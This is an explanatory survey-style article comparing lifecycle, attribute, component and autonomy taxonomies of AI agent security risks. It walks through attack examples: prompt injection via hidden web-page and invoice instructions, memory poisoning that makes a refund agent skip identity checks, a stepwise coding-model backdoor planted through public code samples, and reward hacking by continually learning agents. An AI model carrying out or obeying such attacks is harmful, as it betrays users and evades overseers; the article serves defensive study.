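# Four ways to classify AI agent security risks: by lifecycle stage, trustworthiness attribute, component and autonomy level

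## AI agents and the four ways of sorting their risks

An AI agent is a language model joined to memory, tools and a control loop, so it can act over several steps instead of only returning text. Agents write software, operate web browsers and send email on behalf of their users. Anyone who can steer an agent's output can therefore reach the files, accounts and programs that the agent can reach. Researchers commonly sort the resulting security risks in four ways: by the stage of development or use at which a risk enters, by the trust property it violates (such as privacy or robustness), by the part of the agent it affects, and by how independently the agent acts. Each is a taxonomy, a set of categories with a rule for placing each risk in one or more of them. A taxonomy that makes one kind of risk easy to find may have no category for another.

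### One turn of the loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and one or more language models. The model receives the user's task, plans how to do it and carries out the plan by calling tools. Retrieval tools bring in information, for example by running a search or reading a file. Execution tools change something outside the agent, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Memory holds knowledge and a record of past actions. The agent's environment is everything its tools can interact with.

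Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the address in a customer's file. The agent first observes, meaning that its software puts the user's request and the standing instructions into one input for the model. The model then reasons about that input and plans to find the file, read it, change one line and save it. To find the file, the agent may check its memory for a note from an earlier session about the right folder. To act, the model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary software runs the tool. The tool returns the contents of the file, the software adds them to the model's input, and a new turn begins with that observation. Turns continue until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

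If a chatbot gets a file name wrong, nothing happens until a person acts on it, but an agent that puts the wrong name into a delete command deletes the wrong file. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a step from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong", and adds that actions which look harmless one by one can combine into real damage. An agent's model may also follow a sentence in a customer's file that looks like an order, because the file's contents reach the model through the same input as the user's request.

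Surveys differ somewhat on which components belong to the agent. Zhang and colleagues count four core parts: perception, "brain" (the model that reasons and plans), memory and action. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents Under Threat*, include only perception, brain and action and treat memory as an external resource, arguing that most memory-related risks arise when the agent retrieves outside material. This choice determines whether a hostile record in memory counts as damage to the agent or as something untrustworthy that the agent has encountered.

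Five threats recur throughout the literature:

- Indirect prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself.
- Memory poisoning: an attacker plants false or hostile content in the agent's stored memory, where it can affect tasks that come much later.
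- Backdoors: someone plants a behaviour in a model or agent that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input.
- Tool misuse: the agent uses a tool wrongly or unsafely. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists four forms: passing wrong values to the right tool, choosing a malicious tool over a safe one, using a harmless tool where its use is inappropriate, and trusting a tool's output without checking it. The first and third need no attacker at all.
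- Spread between agents: in a multi-agent system, where several agents exchange messages, tasks or shared memory, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a hostile instruction or a plain mistake can travel along with it.

These five differ in kind. Indirect prompt injection is a way to attack an agent, tool misuse is something the agent does, and spread is something that may follow.

### Attacks, flaws, failures and harms

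*AgentDoG* criticizes existing agent taxonomies because they commonly list prompt injection and unauthorized access as parallel categories, although the first is a source of risk and the second is a consequence. A single case can easily involve both, so whoever classifies it has to choose one label or count the case twice.

It helps to separate the attack (what someone does), the flaw (the weakness that lets the attack work), the failure (the system's departure from correct behaviour) and the harm (what somebody suffers). Suppose the customer's file contains a planted order to email its contents to a stranger. Planting that order is the attack. The flaw is that the agent obeys text it was only supposed to edit. The failure is sending the email, and the harm is the customer's loss of privacy. Kim and colleagues make part of this distinction by listing six attack routes separately from seven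 security risks.

Computer security had the same problem long before language models. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) classified 50 documented flaws, most of them in operating systems, by how each flaw entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it appeared. Every flaw received a label in all three categories. "How" separated intentional flaws from inadvertent ones. "When" had three main answers, development, maintenance and operation, and "where" covered the parts of the operating system, support software, applications and hardware. Of the 50 flaws, 38 entered during development, 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation.

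Landwehr and colleagues classified viruses and Trojan horses (programs that pose as something useful while abusing the user's rights) as intentional flaws, but critics soon objected that these are attacks. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* calls the classification incorrect, repeating the security researcher John Howard's point that if a system has a virus, the flaw is the defect that let the virus in. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, also objected that several of the terms had no accepted definition and that a real attack would fall into several categories at once. The first objection depends partly on how "flaw" is defined. Landwehr and colleagues defined it as any part of a program that can cause the system to violate its security requirements, and they expressly included parts inserted on purpose. A Trojan horse qualifies under that definition,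 but a count of flaws then mixes attacks with the defects that let them in.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates the attributes of a good system (availability, reliability, safety, integrity, maintainability and, for security, confidentiality) from the threats to those attributes and the means of protecting them. The threats form a chain. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system stops delivering correct service. An attack is a malicious fault from outside the system, and it usually succeeds only where the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability.

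The chain can continue from one component to another. When component A fails, its bad output is an external fault for any component B that depends on A, and it can start the sequence again inside B. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same process between whole systems. Terms for problems that spread between components or agents have therefore existed for more than twenty years, though current agent taxonomies may not use them.

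They also show how quickly adding axes multiplies the number of categories. They classify faults from eight viewpoints with two basic values each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Many of those make no sense (a cosmic ray has no intent), and they identify 31 as likely. A missing length check that lets an intruder take over a program is, in their terms, a developmental, internal, human-made, software, nonmalicious, nondeliberate and permanent fault. Such labels are precise, but few people would want to apply them to a thousand incident reports.

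### What a taxonomy is for, and how to tell a good one

The most obvious use of a risk classification is to find omissions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts agent risks into ten categories and grades how well current benchmarks (standard tests) cover each. Coverage is high for unsafe tool use, memory, privacy and multi-agent risks, low for risks from the agent's wider environment, and very low for robustness and reliability. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) applies the same method to taxonomies, comparing its own 15 categories of workplace-agent risk with ten established classifications. Two of its categories, operational failures and strategic failures, have no full match in any of the ten. Such checks can't reveal a risk that is missing from both the list and the material it is compared with.

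A taxonomy can also help a team decide where to put defences. Landwehr and colleagues gave the example of choosing between reviewing code more closely and vetting programmers more closely. If most flaws are accidents, more review and testing should help, but if most of the serious ones are deliberate, better vetting and virus detection may do more. Knowing when a fault arose also helps assign responsibility, because it shortens the list of people who could have prevented it. Avižienis and colleagues list the parties present at each phase of a system's life, with developers and their tools in the first phase and administrators, users, outside providers and intruders in the second.

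Classification also helps people compare studies. Howard and Longstaff wrote their common language because organisations were gathering a lot of security data but each used its own terms, so nobody could combine it.

Howard and Longstaff also proposed six tests of a satisfactory taxonomy. Its categories should not overlap, and together they should leave nothing out. They should be unambiguous, and repeated use should give the same result whoever does the classifying. People should find them logical enough to adopt. Finally, they should be useful, which Howard and Longstaff take to mean that they give insight into the field. For someone defending a system, this means the categories help with a decision. Howard and Longstaff warned that any taxonomy approximates reality and will fall short somewhere. Landwehr and colleagues had already found that they often could not make the categories at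 the finer levels of their scheme both exclusive and complete.

Whether it is reasonable to require categories that do not overlap depends largely on what one is sorting. A single flaw may fit in one category, but a whole attack probably will not, because it may pass through a document, the model, memory and a tool. It seems harsh to reject a taxonomy of flaws because attacks span several of its categories.

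Consistency between classifiers is easier to measure than most of the other criteria, and researchers measure it in different ways. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters independently sorted 30 failures of AI judges into seven root causes and agreed on 29. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.957. The paper attributes the agreement to categories that describe concrete, observable behaviour. The raters were sorting AI judges' errors, not security risks, so the figure can't predict agreement on agent risks. But the explanation suggests that people will apply a label like "sent a file to the wrong address" more consistently than one like "lack of robustness".

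*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) built a taxonomy of coding-agent failures from 185 papers and 547 issues that users had filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When two annotators disagreed, a third led a discussion until all were unanimous. This procedure does not show whether an outsider using the same definitions would choose the same labels.

*EvoRiskBench* (2026) asked 20 outside volunteers with security or AI backgrounds to rate its categories on a five-point scale. Categories for where a risk enters scored 4.24 for clarity and 3.91 for distinctness, and those for its effects scored 4.51 and 4.18. Participants found both groups of categories easier to understand than to tell apart, as one might expect when definitions read well one at a time. They also classified 11 scenarios without seeing the intended labels, which is a better test of whether people apply the categories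 alike, since ratings are only opinions.

### The four axes and the evidence about them

Landwehr and colleagues held that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of whatever it sorts, because it settles in advance which facts to record and which differences count. The theory shows most plainly in the axis, the single question by which the taxonomy sorts. For AI agents the four common axes are these:

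- A lifecycle taxonomy asks when a risk enters or appears, from data collection through training to deployment and use.
- An attribute taxonomy asks which trust property the risk violates, such as safety, privacy, fairness or robustness.
- A component taxonomy asks where in the agent the risk strikes: perception, model, memory or tools.
- An autonomy-level taxonomy asks how far the agent acts without human direction.

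Classifying risks by lifecycle stage and by component asks the same "when" and "where" questions as the 1994 work, but the answers are new. Classifying them by trustworthiness attribute closely resembles part of the 2004 scheme. Neither of the older works classifies by how independently a system acts.

In March 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared the four and argued that each has a blind spot, meaning a risk or a difference between risks that it has no category for. In their view, lifecycle taxonomies miss what happens while an agent is running, attribute taxonomies break up chains of cause and effect, component taxonomies neglect the interfaces between parts, and autonomy-level taxonomies don't adequately cover societies of agents. They propose their own framework as the remedy, so they have a reason to look for faults in the other four. Their criticisms may well be right, but they need independent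 support.

Four kinds of evidence bear on these classifications: proposals, coded reviews, experiments and incidents. A proposal shows which distinctions its authors thought worth drawing, and one clear case that fits none of its categories refutes a claim that it is complete. Coded reviews, in which researchers assign many papers to categories and count them, show what researchers have studied. Kim and colleagues, for instance, reviewed 128 papers, of which 51 presented attack methods and 60 presented defences. Such totals measure research effort, so a category with few papers might represent a rare risk or just an unfashionable one. Experiments can establish that an attack path exists, for example from a poisoned document through memory to a harmful tool call, and can measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. However, researchers define that goal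 separately for each study, and experiments don't show how often real attackers take the path. Incidents show what has gone wrong outside the laboratory, but only where somebody noticed and was willing to publish. Landwehr and colleagues warned that if a system was missing from their collection of 50 cases, this usually meant that nobody had tested it as thoroughly or documented its flaws as openly.

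## Sorting by stage of development and use

Lifecycle taxonomies start long before anyone uses the system. In *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, published in April 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues present what they believe is the first safety survey to cover the whole life of a language model. It draws on over 900 papers according to its abstract, or over 800 according to its introduction. In its table of earlier surveys, the five that deal only with agents all begin at deployment, although an agent inherits the flaws its model already has by then.

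### From data to commercial use

The first stage is data preparation. Developers gather large amounts of text from the web and from open platforms such as GitHub, so an attacker who can publish there can try data poisoning, which means planting examples that will make the finished model misbehave. Defences include checking where data comes from and repeatedly testing the model for signs of poisoning. Attackers can also poison data without adding hostile text. In an attack called RankPoison, the attacker finds human ratings where the rater preferred the shorter of two answers and swaps the labels. A model trained on those ratings learns to give long answers, which take more computation to produce.

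In pre-training, the model learns from the collected text. Wang and colleagues consider active attacks unusual at this stage and discuss the harmful and private material already in the text. The usual defence is filtering. InternLM2's developers, for example, compiled a list of 13 million unsafe web domains. Filtering by domain also removes a lot of harmless text, so many developers add classifiers that judge the content itself. It's not obvious why filtering belongs to pre-training, since it happens before the training run starts. The survey discusses much of it there, but discusses poisoned data under the previous stage.

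Post-training consists of alignment, which trains the model to follow human preferences and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular job. A few harmful examples in the fine-tuning data can undo much of the alignment. One defence limits how much fine-tuning can change the aligned model. Another repairs the model afterwards, for example by merging its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with those of a safe model.

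Model editing changes a small share of the parameters to correct a fact, while unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data. The BadEdit attack uses editing to plant a backdoor, and the DINM defence uses the same kind of technique to find and alter the parts of a model that produce toxic text. Wang and colleagues found no defence designed specifically against malicious editing. They say that editing happens "during deployment" but also that they treat it as part of fine-tuning. In practice, someone can edit a model at several points in its life.

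Once the model is deployed, some users try to jailbreak it with prompts meant to get around its safety rules. A filter can measure how improbable each input is and block the most improbable ones. This works against attack strings that look like gibberish, but probably not against a politely worded instruction.

Wang and colleagues sort the last stage, commercial use, differently from the others. They divide it into truthfulness, privacy, robustness, copyright, ethical and social responsibility, and governance. These headings name properties and duties, much as an attribute taxonomy would. The risks include a coding assistant reproducing someone's code without the proper licence, and the defences include watermarks and records of where content came from. Commercial use also does not clearly come after deployment, and jailbreaks and prompt injection appear in both stages.

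### Following a backdoor from insertion to trigger

The lifecycle view is most useful when a long time passes between the cause of a problem and the damage. Suppose an attacker wants coding agents to write insecure software whenever a request mentions a certain rare project name.

1. The attacker publishes code samples on a public platform, each pairing the project name with an insecure function. The platform could remove them.
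2. A developer collects the samples along with millions of others. Checking the source might reveal that one new account had uploaded them all.
3. During pre-training, the model learns to connect the name with the function. Filters for violence or pornography have no reason to react to ordinary-looking code.
4. The developer aligns the model and tests it. Nobody types the project name, so the tests come back clean.
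5. Another company builds an agent around the model and lets it save and run code.
6. Months later, an honest user mentions the project, and the agent writes the insecure function into a working product.

The backdoor could plausibly survive step 4. Wang and colleagues cite work in which the effects of poisoning as little as 0.1% of the data lasted through extensive fine-tuning.

Someone who investigated only the last step would find a harmless request from an honest user, with no hostile web page or stolen password. An investigator using the lifecycle taxonomy would go back to data preparation, where the flaw entered, and then forward through everyone who handled the data or the model. The taxonomy also separates two kinds of responsibility. The data collector could perhaps have kept the backdoor out. The company that built the agent probably could not have, but it could have prevented the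 harm by having a person review the code before release.

All this assumes that investigators can find out when the flaw entered, which is often hard. Poisoned human feedback, poisoned fine-tuning data, a malicious edit, or a planted record in the agent's memory whose search terms matched the project name could all produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues discuss backdoors of all these kinds. They hope future defences will include better records of data's origins and better ways to identify poisoned samples inside a finished model. Until those exist, investigators will often be guessing when they trace a flaw to data preparation.

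The survey doesn't always sort risks by the stage at which they enter, either. It covers several backdoors against agents in its deployment chapter, under tools, because that is where the agent misbehaves. Some such backdoors may well have been introduced during fine-tuning, so a reader who wants to know what the fine-tuning team should look for could easily miss them.

### Does the lifecycle view treat agents as static?

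Zhang and colleagues accept that this kind of taxonomy is crucial for understanding backdoors and data poisoning. But they object that it treats running agents as "static models" and overlooks problems such as tool abuse and goals that drift over many steps of reasoning. Their comparison table reduces the scheme of Wang and colleagues to data, training and deployment.

That reduction leaves out most of the survey's material on agents. The survey's deployment chapter covers the plain language model first, then single agents, multi-agent systems, communication between agents, and evaluation. The part on single agents covers tools, memory and environment. Under tools, Wang and colleagues distinguish attackers who use an agent as a weapon, for instance to break into websites, from attackers who interfere with the agent's own choice of tools. Under memory, they separate poisoning, theft of stored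 information, and misuse in which the attacker spreads a forbidden request over several turns so that no single turn looks alarming. Under environment, they cover the agent's perception, reasoning and action in turn.

The material on multi-agent systems covers attacks that spread from agent to agent, including CORBA, which uses up computing resources as it spreads. It also covers attacks that intercept or disturb messages, and attacks in which several hostile agents work together, for example to win a debate against honest ones. A separate part deals with the protocols that agents use to reach tools and each other. Tool abuse, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of what the lifecycle view leaves out, has its own subsection.

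Still, the word "static" has some basis in the text. Wang and colleagues describe their framework as following the model's parameters through training until they settle, and they introduce the deployment chapter as dealing with safety after that point. The taxonomy makes almost no further distinctions by time. Apart from the passage on perception, reasoning and action, it subdivides deployment by component and by number of agents, so a jailbroken chatbot, a poisoned memory and a message spreading through a hundred agents all belong to the same stage. Goal drift has no heading, perhaps because it happens entirely within that stage.

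The objection is mostly wrong about what the survey covers but mostly right about how it sorts risks. The deployment chapter contains a good deal about running agents, but labeling incidents by the six stage names alone would put nearly every runtime attack in one category.

### The lifecycle of a running agent

The obvious remedy is to add a second lifecycle that covers each run of the agent. A run begins with set-up and continues through repeated turns of input, reasoning, action and memory update. It may last seconds or days, while the model's lifecycle, from data collection through training to use, may last years.

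Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, use a lifecycle of this second sort. Their June 2026 survey follows an agent through input, planning, decision, tool execution and output, with memory, monitoring and coordination alongside. They write the agent as a set of seven elements, A = ⟨I, P, D, T, M, O, C⟩:

- I is incoming context and observations.
- P is planning, in which the agent considers possible courses of action.
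- D is the decision to take one particular next step or hand it to another agent.
- T is the use of a tool or some other action on the environment.
- M is memory, whether temporary or lasting.
- O is everything visible outside, including side effects.
- C is the channels to monitors, people and other agents.

Planning, decision and tool use can overlap in practice, since many agents alternate between reasoning and acting. Ling and colleagues separate them because they fail differently. The reasoning may be corrupt, the agent may choose the wrong action, or it may use a power it should not have used.

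The notation is most helpful for describing movement. Suppose a shopping agent opens a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's card details to a stranger. The instruction goes from input into planning (I → P), the agent's decision becomes a tool call (D → T), and the details leave the system (T → O). In memory poisoning, hostile content passes from an input or a tool into memory (I → M or T → M) and later enters planning (M → P). Ling and colleagues argue that agent security needs a lifecycle because its main risks travel in this way, and examining only the point of entry misses part of the mechanism. The arrows also show where a defence would act. A permission check at D → T can stop the shopping agent from sending the card details even after the page has corrupted its plan.

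The two surveys use "stage" slightly differently. In the backdoor example, the useful label was the stage at which the flaw entered. Ling and colleagues use stages for when a risk acts, and they separately record where it enters as a "threat surface", such as web content, tool outputs or files. A hostile web page therefore gets one surface and probably several stages. This tells readers more than a single label would, but the stages separate cases less sharply, since planning applies to 227 of the 247 papers in their collection. Memory and coordination channels are also odd things to call stages, because they are parts of the system that exist throughout a run.

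Ling and colleagues do not list training as a stage, so the backdoor in the coding agent would first show up as a bad plan or decision after an innocent input, with no earlier stage to trace it to. Neither survey has a separate stage for set-up, which comes after the model's training and before the agent's first task. During set-up, an administrator might install a tool whose author wrote it to steal user requests. A single person could have prevented this problem by checking the tool.

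### Agents that change themselves

Both lifecycles are simplest when an agent starts each task in the same condition, but many agents change from one task to the next. They may save notes about what worked or write themselves skills, which are stored procedures they can run again.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds reads a forged policy document on Monday and saves a skill that skips the identity check for certain customers. On Friday it uses the skill and pays a thief. Both events fall under deployment in the model's lifecycle, so classifying by that lifecycle doesn't separate the point where the attack entered from the point where it caused harm. In the agent's lifecycle, the error is a memory update at the end of Monday's task and part of the set-up for Friday's. The skill changed the agent's later behaviour, as training would have done, without changing the model's parameters.

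The stages blur further when an agent's parameters change during use. Wang and colleagues briefly discuss agents that continue to learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earns it reward. They warn that continuous learning gives attackers more chances to disturb the agent, and that the agent may find ways to collect reward without doing the job. Users' requests then become training data, so an attacker who can talk to the agent can do some of what once required access to a training set.

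This weakens one of the main practical uses of stages. A company can test a fixed model before release and have some confidence that next month's model will be the same. If the agent rewrites its own skills, the test results may no longer apply. The company could treat every lasting change as a small release, recording what caused it and keeping the old version, although checking each note this carefully might take more effort than the notes are worth. Ling and colleagues recommend, among other defences for agents with memory, keeping records of where stored content came from and having ways to revoke it or let it expire. In the refund case, such a record would connect Friday's payment to Monday's document, a link that the stage labels leave out.

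### What stages still leave out

Even a detailed lifecycle can miss the order of events within a task. For example, one agent might change the amount of a payment and then ask its user for approval, while another gets approval for the old amount and then changes it. Both agents make decisions and use tools, so a list of the stages involved would be identical, but only the second bypasses its user's approval. The arrows that Ling and colleagues draw help with a single sequence, but they help less when an agent goes around the loop twenty times, because "D → T" does not show which turn it refers to.

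Sorting by stage is also difficult when agents interact, because each agent has its own lifecycle. One agent's output is the next agent's input, so a single message belongs to two stages at once. Neither stage name identifies the sender or shows whether the receiver had any reason to trust the message. Stages can also overlap between two models. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in simulated environments could generate training data for future models. If one of those agents picked up a hostile instruction, the old model's deployment problem would also be a data problem for the new model.

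Some risks also appear at nearly every stage. Personal information enters a model with the training data, and developers try to filter it out before pre-training. Unlearning may remove some of what the model has memorised. After deployment, an attacker can try to extract the rest from the model or steal newer information from the agent's memory. The company selling the system may limit the number of queries to make this harder. Wang and colleagues therefore discuss privacy in several chapters. This repetition helps a manager assign work, since different people can act at each stage, but anyone adding up the entries would count the same privacy problem several times.

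## Sorting by trustworthiness attribute

An attribute taxonomy groups all of those privacy problems under one heading, whether the personal information leaks from the training data, the trained model or the agent's memory. Its headings come from a tradition much older than language models.

### From information security to agents

Information security traditionally rests on confidentiality (only authorised people can read something), integrity (nobody changes it without permission) and availability (it is there when people need it). All three were in the 2004 list by Avižienis and colleagues. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) traces how such lists grew. A Microsoft white paper behind Bill Gates's 2002 memo on trustworthy computing named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. After two decades of research, "trustworthy" had come to mean reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability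 and usability. For AI, Wing adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethics, and leaves room for properties not yet identified.

Wing also adapts a formula from formal verification, where M ⊨ P means that a system M satisfies a property P, such as never getting stuck. For a machine-learned model she writes D, M ⊨ P, because whether the property holds also depends on the data D that the model receives. For example, a recruiting tool may be fair to one population of applicants but not to another. An attribute taxonomy sorts risks by which property P fails. The formula does not fit every attribute, because researchers have not yet formalised some properties, such as transparency, and may never do so.

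Later lists include much the same attributes. *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* (2021) covers safety and robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and environmental well-being. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), the European Union's expert group on AI, the OECD and the US standards institute NIST all identified many of the same properties. The lists differ mainly in how they group them. For instance, *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats privacy and security as one requirement and pairs robustness with accuracy, while the 2021 survey pairs robustness with safety.

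Before 2025, researchers applied such lists mainly to language models that returned text. A survey by Liu et al. used seven headings and focused on alignment guidelines, while one by Huang et al. used six and focused on benchmarks. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng et al., 2025) treats this work as only partly useful for agents, because memory, tools and other agents bring new problems.

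### TrustAgent's five attributes

Yu and colleagues call their March 2025 framework TrustAgent. Its appendix defines five attributes:

- Safety means preventing harmful actions and outputs, with protection against both attackers and system failures.
- Privacy means protecting users' data and autonomy, and preventing unauthorised access or leaks when agents communicate.
- Truthfulness means producing accurate, consistent information and keeping misinformation from spreading among agents.
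- Fairness means treating users impartially and sharing resources equitably.
- Robustness means performing stably in varied environments, under uncertainty and under attack.

Another entry, "Others", covers accountability, ethics, transparency and explainability. Security has no heading of its own, but attacks can come under safety or robustness, since the definitions of both mention adversaries.

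Some of these terms cover more than they did for chatbots. In TrustAgent, fairness applies to agents as well as people. One example in the appendix is a few highly capable agents taking up most of the access to a financial service. Another is an overloaded agent at the centre of a network, which looks more like a performance problem than unfairness.

### The six dimensions of September 2026

A newer list comes from Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of 206 works.

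Security keeps the old trio and applies it to agents. Confidentiality covers passwords, private memories and the developer's hidden instructions. Mostafavi writes it as a limit on how much better than guessing an attacker can do:

|Pr(A(x) = k) − 1/|K|| ≤ negl(λ)

Here k is the secret, K is the set of possible secrets, and A(x) is the attacker's answer after sending the agent the input x. A blind guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and talking to the agent should barely improve those odds. The right-hand side shrinks very quickly as the security parameter λ grows. In cryptography λ is typically the length of a key, but a paragraph of hidden instructions has no obvious equivalent. Integrity means outsiders cannot alter the agent's reasoning, memory or tool calls. Availability means they cannot stall the agent, for example by drawing it into endless planning,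 which time limits help prevent.

Safety and operational robustness covers unintended harm. An agent should need a person's permission for anything it cannot undo, such as permanently deleting a file or paying a bill. It should handle tool timeouts, and it should not call tools or open files that its model has made up.

Privacy covers data that the agent sends to outside services, keeps in memory or carries from one user's session into another's. Agents often store memories as embeddings, lists of numbers from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text. One defence adds random noise to meet the standard of differential privacy:

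Pr[F(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are two data sets that differ in one person's record, F is the procedure that processes them, and S is any set of possible results. If ε and δ are small, a result is almost as likely without that person's record as with it, so the result reveals little about that person.

Explainability and verifiability require that developers can link every action to the reasoning, memories and observations behind it. The written reasoning must also be a real cause of the action, not a justification that the model generates to satisfy a safety filter. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes.

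Fairness means that different groups of users get equal average outcomes, written E[U | G_A] = E[U | G_B], and that agents bidding against each other don't secretly fix prices. Accountability means that every action carries a signature tied to a particular agent and is recorded in a log that nobody can alter undetected, so investigators can attribute the action to a user, developer or operator.

Five of the six dimensions nearly match the 2021 list, with security in place of environmental well-being. The differences from TrustAgent are larger, as the labels for a few problems show:

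| Problem | Yu and colleagues | Mostafavi |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks the agent out of its safety rules | Safety | Security |
| A hostile message spreads between agents and drains computing resources | Truthfulness | Security (availability) |
| An attacker plants hostile text in memory | Truthfulness, privacy or robustness | Security (integrity) |
| The model invents a file path | Truthfulness | Safety and robustness |
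| Nobody can trace who was responsible for an action | Others | Accountability |

Mostafavi separates security from safety by intent, which can be hard to establish. An agent may delete a customer database because a web page contained an instruction to do so or because the model misread its task. Asking a person before deleting would help in both cases. TrustAgent's categories don't depend on intent, but this makes its safety category very broad. Mostafavi's list has no heading for truthfulness, so it has no obvious place for a research agent that reports a false statistic without calling any wrong tool.

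### TrustAgent sorts by module first

Zhang and colleagues present TrustAgent as the representative attribute taxonomy. Their table lists TrustAgent's categories as safety, privacy, fairness and robustness, but leaves out truthfulness. The table also does not show that the survey's chapters follow the agent's modules: brain, memory and tools inside the agent, and other agents, environment and users outside it. The survey's full tree of cited works also follows these modules.

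Yu and colleagues use attributes as a second label. Their chapter on memory, for example, links poisoning to truthfulness, theft of stored data to privacy, and gradual misuse over several turns to safety. Fairness hardly appears in the main text. Zhang and colleagues cite one other example of the attribute approach, a survey of agents' memory mechanisms, which seems an odd choice judging by its title.

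This weakens their comparison. If TrustAgent does lose track of how attacks spread, its modules could be the cause as easily as its attributes, and Zhang and colleagues criticise component taxonomies separately. TrustAgent would be better called a combined taxonomy, since it labels risks on more than one axis. Mostafavi similarly defines trustworthiness by six attributes and then sorts the threats by component. Neither survey shows how well a taxonomy of agent attacks would work with attributes alone. Both switch to components when they classify attacks, which suggests that attributes are an awkward way to organise them, although two surveys are limited evidence.

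### Do attributes cut the causal chain?

Zhang and colleagues object that sorting by attribute "severs the Causal Chain" of an attack. They argue that a robustness problem can lead directly to a safety problem, and a fairness problem can grow into an attack on availability. They don't explain the fairness example, but under TrustAgent's broad definition of fairness, it might happen if one agent takes so much of a shared service's capacity that the others eventually can't work.

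Suppose an agent that pays a firm's bills reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction. It sends money to a stranger and attaches a list of customers' bank details. An auditor could record a robustness failure, a safety failure and a privacy failure. These labels don't show that all three failures came from the same invoice, or that blocking the hidden instruction would have prevented them.

A defender of sorting by attribute can reply that attributes are meant to describe consequences, not causes. Avižienis and colleagues kept a system's attributes separate from the chain of faults, errors and failures that threatens them. A hospital that buys an agent wants its patients' records to stay private however an attacker tries to get them. That requirement stays the same when someone invents a new attack, while a list of known attacks has to be updated.

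Attributes therefore suit requirements, audits and compliance checks. Zhang and colleagues grant that they help with compliance checklists. Mostafavi pairs each dimension with a test and a control. For example, fairness goes with equal-treatment tests and balanced scheduling, and accountability goes with audits and signed logs. An auditor could work through such a list without knowing how anyone might attack the agent. The European, OECD and NIST lists overlap so much that some of the evidence might count towards several of them.

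The reply works well for privacy and fairness, which describe how a system treats people. It works less well for robustness, because a lack of robustness is a flaw that can lead to a harm such as a loss of privacy. A list with headings for both will give the same event several labels without showing how the flaw led to the harm. The reply also doesn't fully cover TrustAgent, which uses attributes to describe attacks as well as to state requirements.

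Still, an organisation can require causal tracing. If the firm's developers had met Mostafavi's standard of explainability, their logs would connect the payment to the invoice. Formal verification can also help investigators. Wing notes that when a property fails, the process can produce a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the property, which gives them a place to start. The information about causes is then in the log or the counterexample, regardless of which attribute the risk is listed under.

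### Does breadth cost depth?

In the February version of their preprint *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise a survey by Yu et al., evidently TrustAgent, for focusing on broad trustworthiness, including fairness and ethics, which they say "tends to dilute the technical depth of security engineering".

The worry is reasonable in general. A biased loan decision and a hostile command in a file need different tests and usually different specialists, so a team that has to report on both with a fixed budget will have less time for each. But TrustAgent shows little sign of this problem, because fairness and ethics take up too little of the survey to have crowded out much engineering. It covers many attacks in only a sentence or two, but that is probably unavoidable in a short survey with nearly 150 references. Mostafavi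 gives fairness a full dimension and still discusses permission systems, isolated virtual machines and signed memory records.

Sun and colleagues dropped the complaint about dilution from the August version. They now write only that the Yu et al. survey has different priorities from their own, and they credit it with covering threats, defences and evaluation for single agents and multi-agent systems.

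### Defences, overlaps and conflicts

Sorting risks by attribute gives little guidance on where to put a defence, because attacks on different parts of a system can share a label. TrustAgent's examples of privacy problems include ToolCommander, which plants malicious tools to steal users' queries; Prompt Infection, which copies hostile instructions from agent to agent; and the reconstruction of private text from embeddings. A company could respond to the first by vetting its tools, to the second by checking messages between agents, and to the third by adding noise to stored embeddings.

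Wing posed an open research question about which properties engineers can establish by checking each part of a system and which belong only to the whole. For example, an agent's memory may store addresses correctly and its email tool may send messages correctly, but the agent may still email the addresses to the wrong person.

Counting risks by attribute is unreliable because the attributes overlap. Yu and colleagues put memory poisoning under truthfulness in their main text, but their appendix uses one poisoning attack as an example of a privacy problem and another as an example of a robustness problem. Each choice is defensible, since poisoned records can make an agent repeat falsehoods, leak data or stop working properly. It is harder to defend putting CORBA, the attack that spreads between agents and uses up resources, under truthfulness. CORBA would fit under availability, but TrustAgent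 has no such category.

A tie-breaking rule might help. Sun and colleagues, whose categories also overlap, classify each attack by its first or dominant point of compromise. The equivalent rule for attributes would use the first property that failed, but classifiers would then need to know the order of events, which the labels don't record.

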